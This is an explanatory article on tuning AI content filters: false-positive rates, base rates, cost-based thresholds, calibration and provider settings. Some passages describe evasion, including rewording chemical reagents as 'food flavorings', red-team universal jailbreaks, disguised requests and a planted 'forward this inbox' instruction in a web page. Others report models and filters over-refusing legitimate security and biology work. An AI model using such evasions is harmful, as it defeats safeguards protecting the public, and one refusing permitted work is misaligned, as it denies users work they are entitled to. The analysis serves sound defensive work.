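# Setting AI content filters by domain: fewer false positives without weaker security

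## What an AI content filter does and how it errs

An AI content filter is an automated classifier that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and can block, log or reroute them. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these filters alongside the model, mostly to keep people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. A filter scores the text without direct access to the user's intentions, and the system acts when the score is high enough. Because legitimate requests and misuse can look alike, any filter will flag some legitimate requests and miss some misuse, and the operator has to decide how many of each error to accept.

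### From text to score to action

A filter can read the user's input, the model's output or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that uses one classifier for each. The team trained both classifiers, which are language models, on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. As the answer appears, the output classifier estimates at each token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the whole answer will turn out harmful. The system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes the threshold.

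Classifying the prompt and the answer separately leaves a gap. Attackers got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless when it was classified without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed much of that gap with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt.

The score often combines the outputs of more than one model. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, a linear probe (a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, using almost no extra compute) scores every exchange. If that score passes a first threshold, a larger classifier scores the exchange too, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier,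 and the system flagged 0.05% overall, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges that reached it. The first threshold can be set very low because crossing it doesn't by itself lead to a refusal. A similar cascade at Google DeepMind passes about 8% of traffic to its stronger model, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design.

Other filters grade text by severity. Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm separately on four levels, from safe to high, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The threshold is the lowest level at which the filter acts.

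Filters act on flagged content in different ways. On Azure, a flagged prompt produces an error, and a flagged answer comes back cut short or empty. Some of Microsoft's filters can also run in what Microsoft's *Content filter annotations* calls annotate mode, which reports the flag but lets the content through. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warns some users that a request needs additional safety checks and offers a retry on a faster, less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also describes monitors that automatically move high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI can also temporarily limit an account's access when suspicious signals pass a threshold, as its *Cybersecurity checks* explains.

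Fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model, is gentler than a block for a single request, but its effects can outlast that request. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. No filter flags those turns, so a count of flags leaves them out, even though the original mistake still affects the user.

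### The filter and the model's own refusals

Developers also train the model itself to decline certain requests. To the user, these refusals look the same as a block by the filter, but they are part of how the model writes its answer. They have no separate score and no threshold that an operator can adjust.

Software that calls the model can sometimes tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a block as a response with the stop code "refusal" and the model's own refusal as ordinary text. But Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both arrive under the same stop code and that an attached category identifies the filter responsible, though that category can be empty.

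Anyone who wants to reduce over-blocking needs to know whether it comes from the filter or from the model's own refusals. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted security teams a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model with the cyber filters off, under a program called Daybreak Blue. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* noted that the model on its own still refuses some requests, such as penetration testing of live systems. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests with the filters on and 2% with them off. The set included exploit chains and authentication bypass. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained both to refuse less and to be better at such tasks, completed 95%, so some of the increase may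 reflect skill. A looser filter threshold would have done almost nothing for these requests, though the filter may well matter more on routine defensive work.

Confusing the two also distorts measurements. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological sequences, used language models as the screeners. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, declined to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones. The measured share of toxins caught changes by an order of magnitude depending on whether those refusals count as detections or are excluded.

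### Two errors and four rates

In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because its profanity filter found an obscene word in letters two to five of the town's name. People have since used the term "Scunthorpe problem" for errors in which a filter matches a string of letters regardless of its meaning. Matching only whole words does not prevent these errors. In 2006 a man in Manchester found that a filter had blocked his emails to the council about a planning application because he had used the word "erection" to mean a structure.

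Modern filters judge context far better than a word list does, but they still make the same two errors. A false positive is a benign request or reply that the filter acts on. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful one that it lets through. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests in a day and somebody knows whether each one is harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Filter acts | Filter lets through | Total |
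|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign requests | 320 | 99,480 | 99,800 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Four rates come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

- The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests on which the filter acts: 320 / 99,800, or about 0.32%.
- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches: 180 / 200, or 90%.
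- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful: 180 / 500, or 36%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic on which the filter acts: 500 / 100,000, or 0.5%.

This filter flags only about one benign request in 312, yet nearly two out of three of its flags are wrong. Harmful requests make up 0.2% of the traffic (the base rate), so the small fraction of benign requests the filter flags outnumbers the harmful requests it catches.

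Some misses come from outages, delays or bugs rather than from scoring. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error note attached. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, a bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

### Why a flag rate is not a false-positive rate

A company can get its flag rate directly from its logs, but to measure its false-positive rate, someone has to decide which flagged requests were benign. Those decisions are expensive to make and often debatable, so published figures tend to be flag rates.

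When misuse is rare, the flag rate puts a rough ceiling on the overall false-positive rate. In the table, even if all 500 flags were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.5%. But the flag rate also rises when there are more attackers, even if nothing changes for other users. And its denominator is all traffic, most of which is recipes, homework and office email that no weapons filter would flag. Suppose 2,000 of the benign requests in the table are about biology, and 300 of the 320 false positives fall on them. The false-positive rate for biology requests is then 15%, even though the service's flag rate is 0.5%.

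Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations, or about 19 conversations. They call this an increase in false positives and say it was more noticeable on chemistry questions, the subject the filter was designed to cover. Cunningham and colleagues compare their own refusal rate of 0.05% with that 0.38%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, so the sevenfold difference overstates the improvement. When they rebuilt the older design and ran it on production traffic, it refused 0.073%. Against that baseline, the new system reduces refusals modestly, and its larger improvements are in computing costs and resistance to attack.

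Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that wrong blocks are common in cybersecurity. When a filter blocks a request before any output, the company charges for it only in categories where, as of September 2026, it measures "low volumes of false positives". Those categories include biology but not cybersecurity. However, volume is a count, so a small group of biologists could face a high false-positive rate and still account for few false positives.

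### Security against people who adapt

Security here means how unlikely harmful requests are to get through, including requests from people who study the filter and change their approach. Recall on a fixed test set measures only part of this, because an attacker can try many disguises for a harmful request, needs only one to work, and can then reuse it. Suppose each new disguise has a 10% chance of getting past the filter in the table, which has 90% recall. Someone who tries ten disguises then gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This number is only an illustration, because real disguises are not independent of each other and an operator can suspend an account that keeps setting off flags.

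That is why developers pay people to break their filters, a practice called red-teaming. The main goal is to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues measure serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries. Their rebuild of the older design had 13 in 695,000 queries, and the new system had one in about 198,000. The lower rate is encouraging, but it rests on a single event and could easily have been double or zero.

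Blocking too much can also make the world less safe, because a team that cannot get help finding a vulnerability in its own software may leave it for an attacker to find. OpenAI concedes in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its cyber safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

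### Three ways to get fewer false positives

An operator can move the threshold. In the example, raising it so that the filter acts only on higher scores might reduce false positives from 320 to 100 and catches from 180 to 150. The filter would spare 220 more benign requests but miss 30 more cases of misuse, and it would be no better at telling the two groups apart. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each type of error does and how common misuse is.

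The operator can also separate benign requests from harmful ones more accurately. A better classifier might still catch the same 180 harmful requests but wrongly flag only 100 benign ones. This requires more information or more skill, such as reading the answer alongside the question or combining classifiers that make different mistakes. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks under a fixed limit on false positives. The operator can use such a gain to reduce false positives, catch more harmful requests, or do some of each.

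The operator can also change the rules on what counts as harmful. If general questions about virology move from the forbidden list to the permitted one, and the filter follows the new list, it stops blocking students, but it stops blocking people who want the same answers for worse reasons too. Rule changes affect which blocks count as errors, because developers tend to define a false positive by their own rules. Anthropic defines it as a classifier firing on content outside the intended scope. Under a rule that puts all drug design in scope, blocking an honest chemist counts as a correct flag, even though the chemist's request is benign in the ordinary sense and the chemist would call the block a false positive.

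Better separation of prohibited from allowed content is the only way to reduce false positives without missing more prohibited content or permitting content that was previously banned. When a company announces that its filter now blocks fewer legitimate users, it matters how much of the improvement came from better separation.

A drop in false positives usually comes partly from a looser threshold and partly from better separation of harmful and harmless content. The prototype that Anthropic's red-teamers attacked refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which is too much for any business to accept. Sharma and colleagues then lengthened the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples, and refusals under the same constitution fell to about 1.74%. A looser threshold alone should have let more attacks through, but attacks sampled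 from the red-teaming succeeded less often, so a good part of the gain must have come from better separation. However, nobody had yet designed attacks against the improved version.

The change to Anthropic's biology filter is harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the rules to exempt benign uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on them, which changed both what the filter permits and how well it tells permitted queries from prohibited ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use research can serve both legitimate and harmful ends). The 85% is a change in the flag rate,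 so on its own it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from looser rules.

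## Choosing a threshold from costs, base rates and error budgets

Decision theory gives a rule for setting a threshold from the cost of each type of error and the base rate. Operators who cannot supply those figures often set a limit on false positives instead.

### The cost rule

Suppose a filter's score for a request is p, the probability that the request is harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a benign request and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through, and treat correct decisions as free. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the request through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

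p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the filter should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be benign.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. Multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so an operator only needs to decide how many wrongly blocked requests would be as bad as one miss, without pricing either in dollars.

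Elkan's example of a bank screening card payments shows why the threshold should vary with the stakes. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is honest and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 23%, and a $5,000 payment when it exceeds about 2.3%. By the same reasoning, a filter should have a lower threshold for blocking requests about nerve agents than requests about picking locks.

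Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. An operator could easily count a request's value twice, once as a cost of blocking it and again as a benefit of answering it. That would double the apparent cost of a false positive and set the threshold too high.

### Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. The filter catches 95 harmful requests and flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95 / 5,095, or about 1.9%.

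Better recall would barely improve precision. A filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would have a precision of 2.0%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise precision to 16%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real.

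Based on studies of power stations and factories, Axelsson suggested that staff lose trust in a device when half its alarms are false, but he knew of no such experiments in computer security.

A filter that blocks automatically has no reviewers who might stop trusting its flags, and a precision of 1.9% can be acceptable under the cost rule. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives, the 95 catches justify up to 95,000 false positives, and the filter produces only 5,000. Low precision matters more when a person reviews the flags or when a flag can lead to someone losing their account.

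In those settings an operator can wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. In the example above, a second flag on the same user would raise the probability of misuse from 1.9% to about 78% if the two flags were independent. The increase is usually much smaller because flags on the same user are rarely independent. A toxicologist whose question sets off the filter will probably set it off again with the next one.

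### Three deployments with one classifier

The same classifier can need very different thresholds in different places. Suppose its scores for benign requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and its scores for harmful requests follow one with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. These scores are not probabilities, so the cost rule needs a conversion. At a score of s, the harmful curve is exp(3s − 4.5) times as high as the benign one. Multiplying that ratio by the odds of misuse in the traffic as a whole gives the odds that this request is harmful. The filter should block when those odds exceed C_FP / C_FN, which happens when

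s > 1.5 + ln(B) / 3, where B = (1 − base rate) × C_FP / (base rate × C_FN).

The 1.5 is the midpoint between the two means. B is the ratio of the total weight of benign traffic to that of harmful traffic, where weight reflects both how common the traffic is and how bad an error on it would be. When B is 1, the best threshold is the midpoint, and each tenfold increase in B raises it by about 0.77.

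The table applies the formula to three invented services.

| | (a) Coding assistant | (b) Office assistant | (c) Biology assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C_FN / C_FP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Best cut | 2.27 | 3.04 | 0.73 |
| False-positive rate | 1.2% | 0.12% | 23% |
| Recall | 77% | 49% | 99% |
| Benign requests blocked per million | about 11,700 | about 1,200 | about 232,000 |
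| Harmful requests caught per million | 77 of 100 | 4.9 of 10 | 9.9 of 10 |

If false positives were spread evenly across users, someone who sends the coding assistant 20 requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every four days. The operator would get a steady stream of complaints, nearly all of them justified, because more than 99% of the blocks are mistakes. About a quarter of the misuse would still get through.

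Users of the office assistant would hardly notice the filter, since it would wrongly block each of them only about once every six weeks. But it would miss half of all misuse, which would concern a security auditor. Using the coding assistant's lower threshold would catch only about three more harmful requests per million while blocking about 10,500 more benign ones. That is some 3,700 additional false positives per extra catch, and this operator accepts at most 1,000.

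The biology assistant would wrongly block its user four or five times a day. Many people would give up on it, and the operator would see almost no misuse to justify the trouble, because only ten requests in each million are harmful. The filter would miss about one harmful request for every nine million requests it screens. Some AI developers deliberately accept a milder version of this, blocking a band of probably benign requests as a safety margin.

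Better separation between harmful and benign scores would prevent most of these blocks for the biology assistant's users. If the harmful scores had a mean of 5 instead of 3, the best threshold would give a false-positive rate of about 2% and recall of 99.8%.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a similar calculation in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for detectors of cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, they cover both base rates and costs, and their ratio corresponds to B = 10, the same value as for the coding assistant.

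The team chose those weights by adjusting an earlier version, not by estimating the cost of a cyberattack. The earlier version gave misses a weight of 1, which led to what the team called extremely high miss rates, so they raised it to 5. For one detector design, the final weights increased false positives on ordinary traffic from 0.11% to 0.5%, but reduced the miss rate from 41% to 32% for attacks spread over several turns and from 70% to 51% for attacks disguised in a narrative.

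### Fixing a false-positive budget

An operator who cannot put a cost on misses can set a maximum false-positive rate and choose the threshold that gives the best recall within it. This is the Neyman–Pearson rule. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best test under such a limit compares how likely the evidence is if the request is harmful with how likely it is if the request is benign, and flags the request when that ratio is high enough. In the example above, the ratio rises with the score, so a 1% limit puts the threshold at the score that 1% of benign requests exceed. That score is 2.33, and the recall there is 75%.

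A 1% false-positive budget would give all three services the same threshold, because the calculation doesn't include the base rate or the harm from a miss. The coding assistant's threshold would hardly change. The office assistant would block about 10,000 benign requests per million instead of 1,200, and the biology assistant would miss a quarter of the misuse instead of 1%.

A budget makes sense when users or reviewers will tolerate only a limited number of mistakes. It also makes sense when the operator has plenty of benign traffic but few confirmed cases of misuse, since setting the threshold requires only benign examples. A budget also lets developers compare filters fairly. For example, Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers in their red-teaming comparisons to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, although strictly speaking this limits the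 flag rate rather than the false positive rate.

User preferences can also determine the balance between false positives and false negatives. According to *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018), Google tuned Gmail's spam filter to misfile 0.05% of good email and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach inboxes. People hate losing an important message but don't much mind deleting occasional spam. For account recovery, Bursztein recommends the opposite balance, turning away some legitimate users to keep hackers out.

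Choosing a budget implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, since each threshold is the best one for some ratio between the two. In the worked example, the cost rule would recommend a 1% budget if misuse made up 1 in 10,000 requests and a miss were as bad as about 840 false positives. If misuse made up 1 in 100,000 requests, the same budget would imply that a miss is as bad as about 8,400 false positives. An operator who keeps the budget fixed while misuse becomes rarer is therefore treating each miss as more serious, perhaps without realising it.

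Meeting a budget on future traffic is harder than meeting it on a test set. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for language models that sort legitimate emails from phishing and spam. They set aside 2,000 legitimate emails and had each model score them. For a 1% budget, the filter acts on a new email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored as high or higher. As long as new legitimate emails resemble the ones set aside, each has at most a 1% chance of triggering the filter, averaged over the samples that could have been drawn. Stricter budgets need larger samples, and a 0.1% budget requires at least 999 legitimate examples for this guarantee. The guarantee does not cover changes in traffic, which is a problem for anyone who moves a filter to a new deployment.

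When the team tried to meet the 1% budget by tuning the threshold on ordinary validation data, the filter built on Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. Their own method reduced this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and the team concluded they would not deploy it at this budget. BERT, a much smaller model they had trained for the task, met the budget with either method and kept recall above 99%.

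Strict false-positive budgets can cause filters on AI models to miss even more harmful content. *ExpGuard (2026)* tests filters on financial, medical and legal content. At a 1% false-positive rate, three generations of Meta's Llama Guard caught only 23% to 38% of harmful prompts.

A hard limit also means that a tiny change in the false-positive rate can turn a passing filter into a failing one. Kramár and colleagues sometimes scored detectors against fixed cutoffs but found the sudden jumps too confusing.

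### Objections to the cost rule

Nobody has a defensible estimate of the cost of a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, and the threshold depends heavily on that estimate. With the classifier and base rate that the office and biology assistants share, raising the cost ratio from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases the false-positive rate from 0.12% to 23%, so narrowing the ratio only to that range gives very little guidance on where to set the threshold.

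Every threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a wrongly blocked request (C_FN / C_FP), so the usual argument is that it is better to state the ratio and debate it. The cost of a miss is the size of the harm multiplied by the probability that one answered request leads to it, and it helps to estimate the two separately. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as 10 billion wrongly blocked requests. If one answered request has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to it, C_FN / C_FP is 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 1,000,000. People who disagree about the threshold may therefore agree on how bad the catastrophe would be but not on how much one answer helps an attacker. Experts can investigate that question, though their estimates may still differ by a factor of 1,000.

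Another objection is that the base rate can depend on the threshold itself. The office assistant's threshold is high because misuse is rare there, but misuse may be rare partly because people expect the filter to catch them. If word spreads that half of all attempts succeed, more people will try. When the base rate changes, Elkan's formula updates the odds that each request is misuse by multiplying them by the new odds of misuse in the traffic as a whole, divided by the old ones. An operator can therefore adjust the threshold without retraining the classifier.

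The formula assumes that only the frequency of harmful requests changes, but attackers also change what they write. If they disguise their requests well enough to lower the mean harmful score from 3 to 2, the coding assistant's recall falls from 77% to 39%. Recalculating the best threshold lowers it only from 2.27 to 2.15, which brings recall back to 44%. The operator then needs a better classifier, because no threshold will restore the old performance without blocking too many benign requests. A filter with a false-positive budget set on benign traffic would stay within budget while missing more and more attacks, so operators who use such a budget need to keep testing recall separately.

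The cost rule gives the wrong threshold if the cost estimates are wrong. An operator sees cancelled subscriptions and support tickets, but not the experiment a biologist abandons or the vulnerability a security team fails to fix. If a false positive costs ten times what the coding assistant's operator assumes, the best threshold is 3.04, the same as the office assistant's, instead of 2.27. The service is then wrongly blocking about 11,700 requests per million instead of 1,200. Using an average cost per false positive also ignores repeated blocks on the same person, who may lose far more from the tenth block in a day than from the first.

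The rule can include losses to people other than the operator. Elkan notes that costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness. Counting harm to outsiders doesn't always favor a looser filter, because most of the harm from a miss also falls on outsiders. An operator who ignores them could set the threshold too high or too low, depending on whether it underestimates the cost of false positives or of misses more.

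Operators can also reduce the burden that each false positive puts on users. Bursztein recommends appeals and human review for uncertain cases, and fallback to a weaker model has a similar effect. If a fallback burdens a benign user a tenth as much as a block and prevents just as much harm, the rule allows a probability threshold about ten times lower. This is a reason to attach different actions to different scores. Bista and colleagues propose four tiers for emails: clear the message, send it to an analyst, send it to a specialist or block it automatically. They reserve automatic blocking for emails that score higher than about 99.5% of legitimate ones.

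### Why a threshold needs graded scores

The cost rule assumes that the filter's scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten requests scored at 10% is harmful. Many filters are poorly calibrated. Researchers often measure this by expected calibration error, the average gap between a filter's confidence and its accuracy. *Safety-Flag (2026)* found gaps of 7.6 to 17.8 percentage points in four dedicated filters. Even with a much smaller average gap, an operator using a threshold of 0.1% would have little assurance that scores near it are accurate.

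Test sets also contain far more misuse than real traffic does. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a set in which half the requests are harmful, and it gives one request a 90% probability of being harmful. By Elkan's formula, the same request in traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful has only a 0.09% probability of being harmful, so the coding assistant should let it through.

Operators can choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities if the filter ranks requests well. They can sort past traffic by score and compare the false positives and false negatives at each possible threshold. Elkan recommended this approach for an older kind of classifier whose probabilities were too extreme but whose ranking tended to be right. Some current filters have a similar weakness. *Safety Reconstructed (2026)* found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate filters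 it tested but that their confidence was less reliable.

Ranking helps only if the scores have enough distinct values. Filters built from language models often return only a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", which gives the operator nothing to adjust. *TWGuard (2026)* explains that operators can recover a graded score from the probability the model gives to the first token of its verdict. Some services don't expose that probability, and asking the model to state a number is a poor substitute. In Bista and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o used 10.

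With so few values, small adjustments either have no effect or far too large a one. Tightening the budget for Claude from 5% to 1% changed no results, leaving recall at 87.5%, but tightening it to 0.1% cut recall to 4%. Adding some randomness to GPT-4o's answers and averaging three runs gave 105 distinct values and 73% recall within the 1% budget, but took three times as much computation.

Having a model reason before its verdict can also leave an operator with almost no usable range of thresholds. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 to classify content as safe or unsafe, with or without writing out its reasoning first. Reasoning made the model more accurate on average. But with false positives limited to 1%, it caught 40.0% of unsafe content without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

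The researchers traced the loss to overconfidence. In one case, a Llama model they had not trained for the task initially gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% as the model wrote out its reasoning. Mistakes like this get the same near-certain scores as correct detections. If 5% of benign requests and 80% of harmful ones all score exactly 1, the filter can only flag all or none of them. Flagging them all would exceed a 1% false-positive budget, so the filter catches nothing.

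Na (2026) found a more extreme case in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, which compares a reasoning filter with ResponseGuard, a filter for text and images that gives its verdict without reasoning. The reasoning filter put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive budget. ResponseGuard's scores were spread more evenly, with an average calibration error of 4.3 percentage points, which a simple rescaling cut to 1.5. Na tested only one reasoning filter on one family of benchmarks and was promoting a competing design, but Chegini and colleagues saw the same pattern across several models.

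Operators can still use reasoning. Chegini and colleagues recovered most of the benefits of both modes by combining their scores. Na suggests running a fast filter with graded scores on everything and using slower reasoning only for requests whose intent is unclear.

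## Setting different thresholds for different deployments

The three invented assistants needed different thresholds because their base rates and the consequences of filtering errors differed. The operator of a real service also has to define its "domain" and find a setting that matches it. A threshold chosen elsewhere often gives a different false-positive rate locally, so the operator has to measure the result on the service's own traffic.

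### Four meanings of "domain"

"Domain" can mean a category of harm, a subject field, a product and its audience, or the source of the traffic. Whoever sets a filter has to decide how it should treat a question such as "How many paracetamol tablets would be fatal for an adult weighing 60 kg?"

Each filter looks for one category of harm, such as self-harm, violence or hate speech. A question about poisons is highly relevant to a self-harm filter, somewhat relevant to a violence filter (a poisoner might ask it) and irrelevant to a hate-speech filter. If an operator relaxes only the violence filter, the self-harm filter may still block the question.

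The subject field is the topic of the surrounding work. Almost everyone who asks about overdoses in a long exchange about clinical toxicology is treating or studying them, but the same question is much more likely to come from someone at risk when it appears in a conversation about a painful divorce.

The product and its audience can change the decision even when the field stays the same. A poison-information tool for hospital staff should answer some questions that a homework helper for 12-year-olds shouldn't, although both products deal with medicine.

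The source of the traffic may be the user, a retrieved document, another program or the model itself. If a question about a lethal dose is a heading in a leaflet that a nurse wants summarised, nobody is asking it, and a block only interrupts the nurse's work. The source can also make harmless words suspicious. "Forward this inbox to the address below" is an ordinary request from a user but a likely attack when it appears in a web page the model is reading.

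A single threshold for "medical" content would treat all these cases alike. The product and the source are usually the easiest to act on because the operator knows them before a user types anything.

### The settings that providers offer

On Azure, the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm block content of medium and high severity by default. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can change the lowest severity blocked, separately for each category and for prompts and answers. Customers need approval to turn one of these filters off or have it annotate without blocking. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control, and Microsoft currently accepts no new managed customers. Customers can turn the filter for jailbreak attempts on or off without approval.

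Azure operators attach these settings to a deployment, which is one installed copy of a model. They can also use a request header to select a different saved configuration for a single call. In the newer Azure portal, Microsoft lets ordinary customers override the controls for the four harms but not delete them.

Google lets developers set their own filter thresholds in the Gemini API, the interface through which they call its models. Google's *Safety settings* lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. All are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models' own behaviour safe enough for most uses. Developers can choose to block content with a high probability of being unsafe, a medium or high probability, or a low, medium or high probability. They cannot adjust the protections against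 what Google calls core harms, such as content that endangers children.

Google's old default was stricter and blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm in every category. An application that never set a threshold could therefore have lost this filter when it moved to a newer model.

Google also sells Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the platform's adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a code sample on the same page still gives the older default. Operators would do better to set a threshold explicitly than to rely on the default. Two settings stop the filters from blocking. "Off" returns no scores, while "block none" returns scores that operators can use to apply their own rules, but Google restricts access to it.

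Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers of Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers, set a filter strength of None, Low, Medium or High for each category, with separate levels for prompts and responses, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. The strength determines how confident the classifier must be before the filter blocks content. At High, the filter blocks content even when the classifier's confidence is low, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The console's defaults are Medium for five harm categories and High for prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings* by Turbot, a vendor of cloud-management software.

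| | Azure | Gemini API | Vertex AI | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter grades | Severity | Probability | Probability and severity | Confidence |
| Default | Blocks medium and high | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later | Medium strength for most categories, per Turbot |
| Strictest setting | Low | Block most | Block low and above | High |
| Loosest setting that still blocks | High | Block few | Block only high | Low |
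| Limits on customers | Approval needed to turn harm filters off or only annotate | Core protections fixed | "Block none" restricted; some filters fixed | None is an ordinary choice |

"High" is the loosest blocking setting on Azure and the strictest on Bedrock, so an operator who copies a configuration from one to the other could reverse how strict the filter is. Microsoft advises customers to start with strict filtering by choosing "higher severity thresholds", but a higher threshold on Azure blocks less. Sending a few test prompts after any change would catch this kind of mistake.

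### Which settings move a threshold and which change the rules

If the classifier never made a mistake, every probability would be 0 or 1, and moving Gemini's setting from "block most" to "block few" would change nothing, because that setting only determines how certain the classifier must be to block content. Moving Azure's setting from medium to high would still unblock a lot of content, because it determines how severe content must be to be blocked. Although Azure's setting works like a threshold, moving it mostly changes which content is allowed.

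The effect of changing a threshold on a particular field depends on what else shares the severity level. On Azure's violence scale, Microsoft classes historical references to genocide as medium even when they don't endorse it, although it also lists history among the contexts in which violent terms are safe. A site that teaches the history of the Holocaust could therefore trigger the default filter. Its operator could raise the threshold to high, but the site would then also stop blocking instructions for violence against a person, which Microsoft classes as medium too. The operator needs a rule that exempts history, which a severity setting can't provide.

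Stricter settings have the same problem. Azure's low level for self-harm includes personal experiences and requests for professional help, and Microsoft's example is someone asking for advice after a friend's death. An operator who chose the strictest setting for a children's app would block children asking for help.

Under the cost rule, a filter should consider both how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity settings leave out likelihood, and probability settings leave out severity. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me", which might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though a reader might find the second sentence more severe.

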